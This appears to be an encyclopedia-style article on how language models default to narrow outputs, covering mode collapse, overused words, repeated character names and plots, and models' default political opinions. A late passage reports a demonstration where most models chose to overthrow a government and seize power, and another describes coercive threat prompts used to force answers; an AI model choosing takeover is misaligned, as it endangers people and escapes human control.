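# Default styles and opinions of large language models, and how they narrow the range of outputs

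## How a language model chooses one answer among many

A large language model is a neural network that computes which pieces of text are likely to follow a given text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a user asks an assistant a question with many good answers, the reply tends to come from a small set of answers in a familiar style, and assistants from rival companies often draw on the same set. Researchers call these tendencies the model's defaults. They also study how the range of stories, essays and ideas changes when many people rely on the same defaults.

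Any word is a valid answer to a request to pick a word, and young American adults know between 30,000 and 100,000 words, according to estimates reported by Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to pick a word, several times each. The 816 answers contained only 122 different words, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

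### From probabilities to words

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and the network computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. This cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before sampling. Temperatures below 1 increase the differences between them, temperatures above 1 reduce the differences, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

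Every answer involves chance, but chance does not guarantee variety. Suppose a model gives "serendipity" a probability of 0.9. Eight requests will produce eight identical answers about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If the model spread its probability evenly over a thousand words, the chance of even one repeat among the eight answers would be under 3%. The sampling step is the same in both cases, but the probabilities differ. Statisticians call the most probable answer the mode. Mode collapse means that nearly all the probability sits on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable.

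### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities in stages. In the first and longest stage, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large corpus of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has little tendency to answer a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009.

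Everything that turns a base model into an assistant goes by the name of post-training. Lambert divides it into three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, and mainly teaches it the format of a reply.
- Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those judgements first train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.
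- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum or a piece of code that has to run.

A model's favourite word can appear partway through training. OLMo 3.1 32B is an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage, and Parikh asked each copy about 200 times to pick a word. The base model never produced "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 2%.

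### Defaults and capabilities, biases and errors

A default is what a model produces when the prompt leaves the matter open. It is a poor guide to what the model could produce on request. When Parikh asked for a fruit, "orange" came up in only 3 of 828 answers, although the models can produce the word. Changing the request also changes the answers. When asked for an unusual fruit, a panel of 44 models mostly answered durian or rambutan.

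The same distinction appears in mathematics, where it is easier to measure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, gave versions of the open model Olmo 3 sixteen attempts at each of a set of school mathematics problems. The base model was right on 56% of attempts, and a version with full post-training for reasoning was right on 93%. Yet every version, including the base model, solved 94 to 97% of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts. Post-training mostly changed how often the models produced the right answer and barely changed whether they could produce it at all.

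A model can also be biased without making errors. A single wrong answer is enough to show an error, but it takes many answers to detect a bias, which is a consistent lean relative to a stated reference. For example, "oak" is a good reply to "Name a tree", but it made up 95% of the models' answers in Parikh's census and only 31% of the first answers in published surveys of American undergraduates from around 2004. Relative to those students, the models are strongly biased towards oak.

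A claim that a model is biased means little without a stated reference for comparison. When the surveys asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, while the models named it in only 2 of 820 answers. The models lean strongly away from the United States compared with the students, but hardly at all compared with an equal-odds choice among the world's roughly 195 countries, which would produce it about four times in 820. Researchers who study training usually use the base model as their reference, which gives a different result again.

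### When sameness is a cost

A language model should give everyone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" the same answer, because any other answer would be wrong. But if it gives the same plot to a thousand people who ask for a story, it has failed most of them, even if the story is good.

Most requests fall somewhere between these two. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to which differences a user would care about. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A question about how many divisors 196 has allows different methods but only one result. Riddles should differ in their creative content, not just in a few words. To check whether ordinary readers see it this way, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to judge whether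 pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. Half were given the relevant definition and half were not. The majority verdicts of the two groups matched closely (a correlation of 0.90). The study was small, though, and the readers without definitions agreed with each other less about creative writing (74%) than about questions with one right answer (99%).

A single reply can call for both consistency and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The reply should give the same facts about drug interactions and safe doses every time, but cover a wide range of treatments.

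Some sameness can also be reasonable when a question looks open but is really uncertain. Suppose a model estimates that a claim is 80% likely to be true. Replying "probably" every time serves users better than replying "yes" to four users in five and "no" to the fifth, which adds variety but misleads everyone a little. A sharply peaked distribution is therefore not a defect in itself, but it becomes one when it excludes answers that users would have wanted.

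### Three kinds of variety

People who complain that AI output "all sounds the same" may mean any of three things, which Dhingra also distinguishes. One model may repeat itself when it gets the same prompt again (within-model repetition). Different models may give similar answers to the same prompt (cross-model convergence). Or the texts of many people who use these models may grow more alike (homogenization). These can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Two models each get the request to pick a word four times, before and after an update:

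| | Model A | Model B | Different words per model | Words the models share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | apple, lantern, river, hello | apple, lantern, river, hello | 4 | all 4 |
| After | apple, apple, apple, apple | lantern, lantern, lantern, lantern | 1 | none |

The update eliminates the variety within each model and takes the two models from complete overlap to none. Reversing it makes each model more varied but the two more alike. Jain and colleagues suggest that reducing repetition within models may also reduce the similarity between them, which may often happen but isn't guaranteed.

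A model that gives the same answer every time can still add to the variety across models. In Parikh's census, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered gouda in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, but gouda is not the usual answer among models.

The variety among users' texts depends on the models themselves, which ones people use, what they ask for and how much of the reply they keep. Suppose a hundred writers each need a name for a fictional town and, unaided, come up with sixty different names between them. They all switch to one model, which used to offer two names and now, after an improvement, offers ten. Although the model now offers five times as many names, the group's total has fallen from sixty to at most ten. If each writer could think of only three names alone, each now has ten to choose from and may correctly feel that the tool has widened their options.

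### The first studies

The term "mode collapse" entered the discussion of language models largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a forum post from November 2022 by a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus borrowed the term from research on an older type of generative model with a similar fault. The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had been post-trained to follow instructions.

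When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, with probabilities above 99% on many of the tokens. The reply, janus noted, was always that there is no one answer to the question. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on other numbers. Changing the wording sometimes changed which number was most likely, but there was almost always one clear favourite, with a probability of anywhere from 10% to 70%. The probabilities remained uneven even when the prompt described the number as the roll of a fair die.

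Two further experiments in the post suggested that this was more than a shortage of randomness. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense, with no stage of sensible variety in between. When janus rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, it usually accommodated the change and then returned to almost the same ending. However, when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers more evenly than davinci did, so it was capable of variety that it didn't show by default.

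janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but soon added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning, partly on model outputs that human raters had scored highly. A follow-up post from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, and even some cases where an RLHF model was less certain of its output than a base model. RLHF could still have contributed, because the highly rated outputs came from models that OpenAI had already trained in some way, and the collapse may have begun in that earlier training. janus also passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that ended every story at a wedding party after OpenAI had trained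 it too heavily on a reward for positive sentiment.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained their own models, so they did not have to guess at OpenAI's methods. They trained one version of LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts with SFT alone, and another with SFT followed by RLHF. The RLHF training included a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model drifts away from its SFT version. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but a third test, which counted how often the summaries contradicted each other, found no clear difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF, which is consistent with the model settling into one style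 regardless of the input.

The RLHF model's summaries were less varied than the SFT model's but better, including on news articles unlike its training data. Kirk and colleagues tried to restore the variety with a stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied SFT version, but this lowered both quality and variety. The evidence for this loss of variety comes from summarisation. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suited short texts and those answers were long.

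The comparison also began after SFT, so it could not show how much variety SFT had removed. Later work suggests that it was a lot. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that the answers of four open models were already strikingly similar after SFT, and that later stages made them only slightly more similar. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) returned to random numbers, using a hundred lead-ins that ranged from a playful drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is". The base models had different favourites for different lead-ins. After SFT the lead-in hardly mattered, and the models' choices closely matched those the base model had made for one of the lead-ins.

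## Recurring words, names, phrases and layouts

A model's favourite word is easy to spot when the whole answer is one word. In longer replies, defaults appear in the vocabulary, sentence patterns, tone, layout and plot. A single instance, such as the word "crucial" or a character called Elias, looks harmless, and the habit becomes visible only in counts over many texts.

### Overused words

Researchers identify an overused word by dividing how often it occurs by how often they would expect it to occur. They can get the expected frequency by having a model finish a sentence that a person wrote and using the person's ending as the baseline. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021 and cut each in half. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a new second half, and Juzek compared its first twelve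 words with the first twelve words of the original second half.

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists', a ratio of about 324. "Additionally" appeared 421 times in the model's text and never in the journalists'. To avoid dividing by zero, Juzek adds 0.5 to every count, which gives ratios of 314 for "emphasize" and 843 for "additionally". Such ratios favour rare words. "Additionally" has the higher ratio, but it appeared in only 0.4% of the model's continuations, compared with about 5% for "emphasize".

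Researchers can also identify words that language models overuse by comparing published text with trends from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They extended each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared that projection with the actual share of abstracts containing the word. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected and "underscores" 13.8 times. For common words, the difference in percentage points is more informative than the ratio. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

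By the study's thresholds, 454 words were unusually frequent in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021 at the height of the Covid pandemic. The pandemic words were nearly all about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". The 2024 words were nearly all style words, two thirds of them verbs such as "underscores", and no discovery in biology explains their sudden rise.

The same figures give a minimum for how many authors used AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) work through the example of "these" in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, the word appeared in 50% of the abstracts in their sample, against 33% expected from the 2018–2022 trend. The ratio is only about 1.5, but the gap is 17 points, so if AI caused the whole gap, at least 17% of the abstracts had been through a language model. The true minimum is higher, because AI can add "these"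 only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. Even if every abstract that went through a model ended up with "these", their share would have to be 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%.

Using a large set of marker words rather than one, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI writing or editing by December 2025. Kobak and colleagues had estimated at least 13.5% for 2024 abstracts. Much of the difference comes from the method, since Holzwarth and colleagues' method gives 31% for 2024 abstracts, though in a somewhat different collection of papers. Full papers also have a higher rate than abstracts because one edited paragraph is enough for the whole paper to count. In extracts of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

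The habit also appears in many other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found the Korean verb for "go beyond" in 12.2% of abstracts from 2026, four times the expected 3.0%. Juzek found verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. A likely reason is that English dominates the training data, so models that learn to overuse a word in English also overuse its nearest equivalents in other languages.

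Juzek also checked whether each language's twenty most overused words had become more common in real news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. On average they rose by 15.1%, while a comparison set of ordinary words fell by 4.5%. The changes ranged from a rise of 89% in Romanian to a fall of 33% in Persian, and the words became rarer in eight languages. The collection's mix of news sources changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this. The result also depends on which words are included, since the average rise was 9.9% with fifty words per language instead of twenty.

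These trends cannot show whether a person or a model chose the words. A scientist who has read many AI-edited papers may start writing "underscores" unaided, and the method counts that as AI use. Kobak and colleagues suspect that such borrowing is slower and has a much smaller effect than direct use, but their data cannot separate the two. Other writers now avoid the notorious words, which lowers the estimates. The estimates also depend on a straight-line projection that gets less reliable the further it extends past 2022, and Juzek notes that many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before then. Surveys provide the best outside support for the estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI for help with writing.

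### Sentence patterns

Punctuation and sentence structure have also changed, though on a different schedule. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted four features common in AI text across about 490,000 English web pages from a public archive. The features included a list of 27 words, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial", and the contrast "it's not just X, it's Y". They also included the Oxford comma, which comes before the "and" in a list of three or more items and so roughly tracks the models' habit of listing things in threes. The table gives uses per 10,000 words on pages published since ChatGPT's release.

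| | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Use of the vocabulary doubled within a year and then levelled off, while em dash use barely changed until 2025 and then nearly doubled. The contrast construction is still rare, at about one use in every 4,000 words, despite its reputation as a sign of AI writing.

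These counts include human writing, so like the word trends, they may include habits that people borrowed from AI. Bestvater and colleagues also ran the pages through a detection program, which flagged 10% of a random sample from July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI. It flagged over a third of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web. The program also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, most of them presumably false alarms.

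Shaib and colleagues found that models reuse syntactic templates, meaning the same sequence of grammatical categories filled with different words. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), who cite this earlier work in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, looked for a more abstract kind of repetition, in what each part of a reply does for the reader.

### A template for sympathy

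Researchers collected 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three models replied to each post, and people with a background in psychology wrote replies for comparison. Human annotators marked every phrase that used one of ten tactics, such as giving advice or validating the person's feelings. This turned each reply into a sequence of tactics that the researchers could search for patterns.

One flexible template fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies. It may open with an expression of sorrow. It then restates the problem, validates the person's feelings, and gives advice and information interspersed with reassurance or encouragement. In one example, a person described flying into a rage over a video game. The reply expressed sorrow, called the passion understandable, listed six numbered tips, each under a bold label, and ended with a reminder that well-being matters more than any game.

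The template also fitted 40% of the human replies. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the conclusion, because the researchers had developed the template on these same replies. A second study used newer models, a thousand new posts and a language model as the annotator. In that study, the template fitted 60 to 83% of model replies and only 6% of popular Reddit comments. The human figure fell partly because 68% of the Reddit commenters described an experience of their own, a tactic the template doesn't include. The models in the first study never did this, which is arguably appropriate, since they have no such experiences.

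In the second study, replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o were just as regular in length, averaging 179 words with a standard deviation of 8. The Reddit comments averaged 183 words with a standard deviation of 99. The models were told to stay under 150 words, which probably made their lengths more uniform, even though GPT-4o exceeded the limit.

Readers in the first study rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones, at about 4.2 versus 3.7. Someone who gets a single reply has no reason to notice the template, because it only shows across many conversations. A person who returns to a model every week for comfort will see it sooner than the raters did.

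Warmth is part of a wider assistant manner that Juzek describes as positive and hedged. In an early example of the hedging, an older OpenAI model was asked whether bugs are real and kept replying that there is no one answer.

### Names and plots in fiction

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined over 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that more than a third involved some kind of fiction, though a small group of heavy users accounted for much of it.

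*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines 44,782 stories generated by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given items, of the kind that might appear in a set of pictograms, but the model chose the names. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Real popularity does not explain this. Leo is the most common name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but it accounts for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the births.

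The study's main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories share a name. With no special instructions, it was 7.3%. Asking the models to avoid clichéd names did not help and, if anything, made the repetition slightly worse. Giving each model a list of its twenty most common names and forbidding them worked better, but the models then overused other names: Hemlock for Google's Gemma 3, Rowan for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, and Fitzwilliam for a version of Gemma that other researchers had retrained to avoid overused phrases.

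Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare banning names to squeezing a balloon, and write that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones. But in their own figures, the chance of a shared name fell to about 1.6% with the ban in place, so most of the repetition disappeared. The names did become stranger. The share of characters with a name found in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Meta's Llama 3.3 rarely named anyone by default, but when given a list of forbidden names, it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

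Keeping a running tally of the names in a model's stories worked best. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and then proposed several sets of names, and a program rejected any set containing a name that was already too common. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept the proportion of real names much closer to normal. The tally also catches new favourites as they emerge, which a fixed list of blocked names can't do.

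Plots are harder to count, but they seem to repeat too. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, reports a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote from one prompt, with the country varied. Most of the stories followed a single plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. Elkins cautions that early experiments with specially trained models and direct control of the settings produced much livelier fiction, so such findings may reflect how researchers prompted the models more than what models can write.

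In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how stories move from sentence to sentence, a finer level than plot. They took published stories from *The New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and a free website, and cut each one off partway through. Four versions of the open model Olmo 32B, one from each stage of training, wrote the rest, and the researchers compared these endings with the originals.

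One measure was how unevenly a passage changes topic. A program turned each sentence into a vector and measured the distance to the next. Li and colleagues then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A passage with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 scores 0.87, while one with distances of 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 0, even though both cover the same total distance.

On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's endings were 8.0% less uneven than the originals, and this gap grew to 15.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.2% by the end of post-training. Surprise, curiosity and conflict also became rarer, and neutral sentences more common. The three kinds of story differ clearly in style when people write them. Over 90% of that difference disappeared in the fully trained model's endings, even though the model was given at least 40% of each story as a guide to the author's style.

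Over a third of the final shortfall in unevenness was already present in the base model, so post-training cannot fully explain it. The change between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version is hard to interpret, because the base model continued the text while the later versions received an instruction in a chat format. The further drop after supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence that post-training has an effect, since those versions all received the same instruction. A later section covers the lighthouse keepers that recur in AI fiction, whose source researchers have traced in one model's training data.

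### How to tell the models apart

Models share many habits, but each also has its own. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models of 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. On new replies it named the right model 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They then removed information step by step to see what the classifier relied on:

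| What remained of the reply | Correct |
|---|---|
| The full text | 97.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the layout marks | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone was nearly enough to identify the model. The OpenAI model often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Anthropic's wrote "according to the text" and "based on". Layout also helped identify the model, which is more surprising because the classifier saw no words, only the positions of bold type, headings, lists and similar formatting. The OpenAI model tended to put the key point of each list item in bold and add headings, whereas many of Anthropic's replies had neither. Layout revealed little about base models, which mostly write plain text, so these habits come largely from post-training. One cause may be that reward models give higher scores to long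 answers and lists, which a later section examines.

Models can also inherit habits from each other. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier that had distinguished versions of the two models with 96.5% accuracy distinguished the newly trained ones with only 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a classifier trained without xAI's Grok was tested on Grok's replies, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier's high accuracy on the five original models does not mean that they wrote very differently, since it can use small differences as long as they are consistent.

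*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) reviews several studies in which models' fingerprints survived paraphrasing or translation, and looks for similar fingerprints in models that also handle images. Juzek's rankings of overused English words were similar for GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku (a correlation of 0.85), but much less similar for GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini (0.46). Names also differ between models. Tiber was a favourite of Gemma 3 in English, but of no other model in the study.

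### Which habits have faded

"Delve", the best-known AI word, is already in decline. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 words suspected of being linked to LLMs in 1.25 million papers from the publisher MDPI. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of papers in 2021 and 4.9% in 2024, then fell to 2.1% in 2025. Thirty of the 80 words became less common that year, including "intricate" and "meticulously". Less well-known words kept spreading, with "underscoring" rising from 8.3% to 17.2% of papers and "robust" from 28.6% to 41.8%.

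The models were poor at identifying these habits. When Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 for typical AI words, the suggestions included "moreover", "furthermore" and "thus", all of which had become rarer since 2021.

"Delve" may have declined because newer models use it less or because authors have learned to delete it, and the cause can't be determined from published papers. The cause is also unclear on the web, where AI vocabulary and the "not just X" contrast became less common in early 2026 while em dashes and Oxford commas kept increasing. Half a year is also too short a period to establish a trend.

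Tests on the models themselves avoid this problem because no author has edited the output. In the character-name study, Elias was the most common name in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stories in all four languages. Names repeated about a fifth as often in GPT-5.4 Nano's stories. Switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, did not reduce the repetition. The study covered only small or openly available models, and no flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

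## Default opinions and stated preferences

Models also have defaults in politics, ethics and other matters of opinion. A user who asks whether the rich pay too much tax may get a firm view, a set of arguments for each side or a statement that an AI has no opinions. Any of these can be a default, just as "oak" is the default tree.

Researchers elicit these defaults in three main ways. They can put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of human respondents, which shows whose views the answers resemble. They can make the model choose between two outcomes thousands of times, which shows whether its choices form a consistent ranking. They can also ask for ordinary text, such as an essay or a piece of advice, and score its stance and framing. Ordinary text most resembles what users see, but it is the hardest to score because somebody has to decide what counts as a slant.

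### Comparing models with the American public

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early large comparison of language models' answers with Americans' in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer letter rather than sampling answers, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. This let them compare the probabilities with the shares of respondents who chose each answer, in the whole sample and in 60 demographic groups.

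Their measure of agreement takes the order of the options into account, so that "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does. For each question it is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 means a perfect match.

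*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces a question from this collection about federal spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% called an increase a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not happen. If a model always answers "a top priority", 34.0% of the public is one step away from it, 8.2% two steps and 3.9% three, so W is about 0.62 and the agreement is 1 − 0.62/3, or 0.79. A model that always answered "should not happen" would score 0.21. But a model that gave all four options equal probability would score 0.71, so a score of 0.7 or 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

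Each of the 60 groups matched the public better than any of the nine models did. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Post-training also changed which groups the models' answers resembled. The table shows how closely two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003, agreed with Americans of different political views.

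| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model's opinions were closest to those of moderates, and the post-trained model's were closest to those of liberals. Other post-trained OpenAI models shifted similarly and also moved towards the opinions of people with higher incomes and more education. On religion, however, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives. AI21's post-trained model hardly differed from the base models, so the shift depends on how a developer post-trains a model.

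The raters whose judgements OpenAI used may have caused this shift. The groups that its models matched best resemble the raters described in an earlier OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models.

The study's table shows that text-davinci-003 agreed less with every group than davinci did, including liberals, although the usual summary of the study is that post-training made the models more liberal. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no group of people is that united. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99%. On contentious topics, its answers looked like the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the dissent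 found within those groups.

### A lean and a loss of spread

That model had two separate problems, and an example shows the difference. Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy and 40% opposes it, and a model answers "support" 98% of the time. The model's preferred answer matches the majority's, so a test that records only that answer would not detect a problem. But the model has lost nearly all of the population's spread of opinion. Two people picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, while two of the model's answers would differ only about 4% of the time.

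Suppose a second model answers "support" 40% of the time and "oppose" 60%. Its answers have exactly the same spread as the public's, but it leans towards the public's minority view. The second model scores 0.80 on Santurkar and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.62 for the first.

On a single question, the first model's 38-point overstatement of support is hard to distinguish from a political lean, but the two problems can be separated over many questions. For example, ten questions might each split the public 60/40, with a left-wing majority on five and a right-wing majority on the other five. If the model gives the majority view 98% of the time, half of its answers are left-wing on average, just like the public's. It has no overall political lean, but it almost never expresses a minority view.

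Temperature gives a rough way to tell the two apart in a real model, because it can flatten the model's probabilities but can't change which answer is most likely. Jo compared a small Llama model's answers to these survey questions with the public's and found an average distance of 0.22. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced this to 0.11. This suggests that about half of the mismatch came from how concentrated the answers were, and the other half from giving the options the wrong order or relative weights, which no temperature can correct.

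Models can also fail to reproduce differences between groups. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared what models produced for different countries with survey data on six dimensions of culture. The models' results for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. This can make a model look well matched to any country whose real score is near the middle, even if the model doesn't distinguish that country from the others. The study proposes a measure that corrects for this bias towards the middle.

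### What happens when researchers force an answer

People rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, and models may behave differently when asked to do so. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* using the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". The quiz offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had used the quiz on language models instructed the models to pick one of the four answers.

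Without that instruction, most of the ten models in the study rarely picked one. Three of the four GPT models never did, and even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. Röttger and colleagues then tried stronger and stronger instructions. In one, they added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and in another, that the user's grandmother would also die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and Meta's Llama 2 models stopped answering once the threats began.

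Small changes in wording also moved the results. When asked to "state" its opinion of each statement instead of how it "perceives" the statement, GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. For both models in this experiment, the two most distant results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

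Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found the same weakness in five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from international surveys and changed only the presentation by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also found that a model's agreement with a culture on some topics poorly predicted its agreement on others, so a short questionnaire can't establish that a model is culturally American, for example.

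The objection has limits, though, because both models in Röttger and colleagues' experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz by citing earlier work by Rozado, in which models leaned the same way across a range of political tests. Santurkar and colleagues' main results also held when they changed the prompts and the order of the options. A forced questionnaire can therefore detect the general direction of a political lean, but the exact position it gives is close to meaningless unless averaged over many wordings.

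An answer chosen from fixed options can mislead even when a model gives it consistently. The Decoder, a news site about AI, described an interactive demonstration by the organisation CivAI in which models had to choose from a fixed set of responses to a government they had the power to stop. Most chose to overthrow it and take power themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing, which looks like indifference in a table of results. In its explanation, however, it objected to the limited options and described its choice as a failure of the question's framework, not a recommendation.

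### Preferences over outcomes

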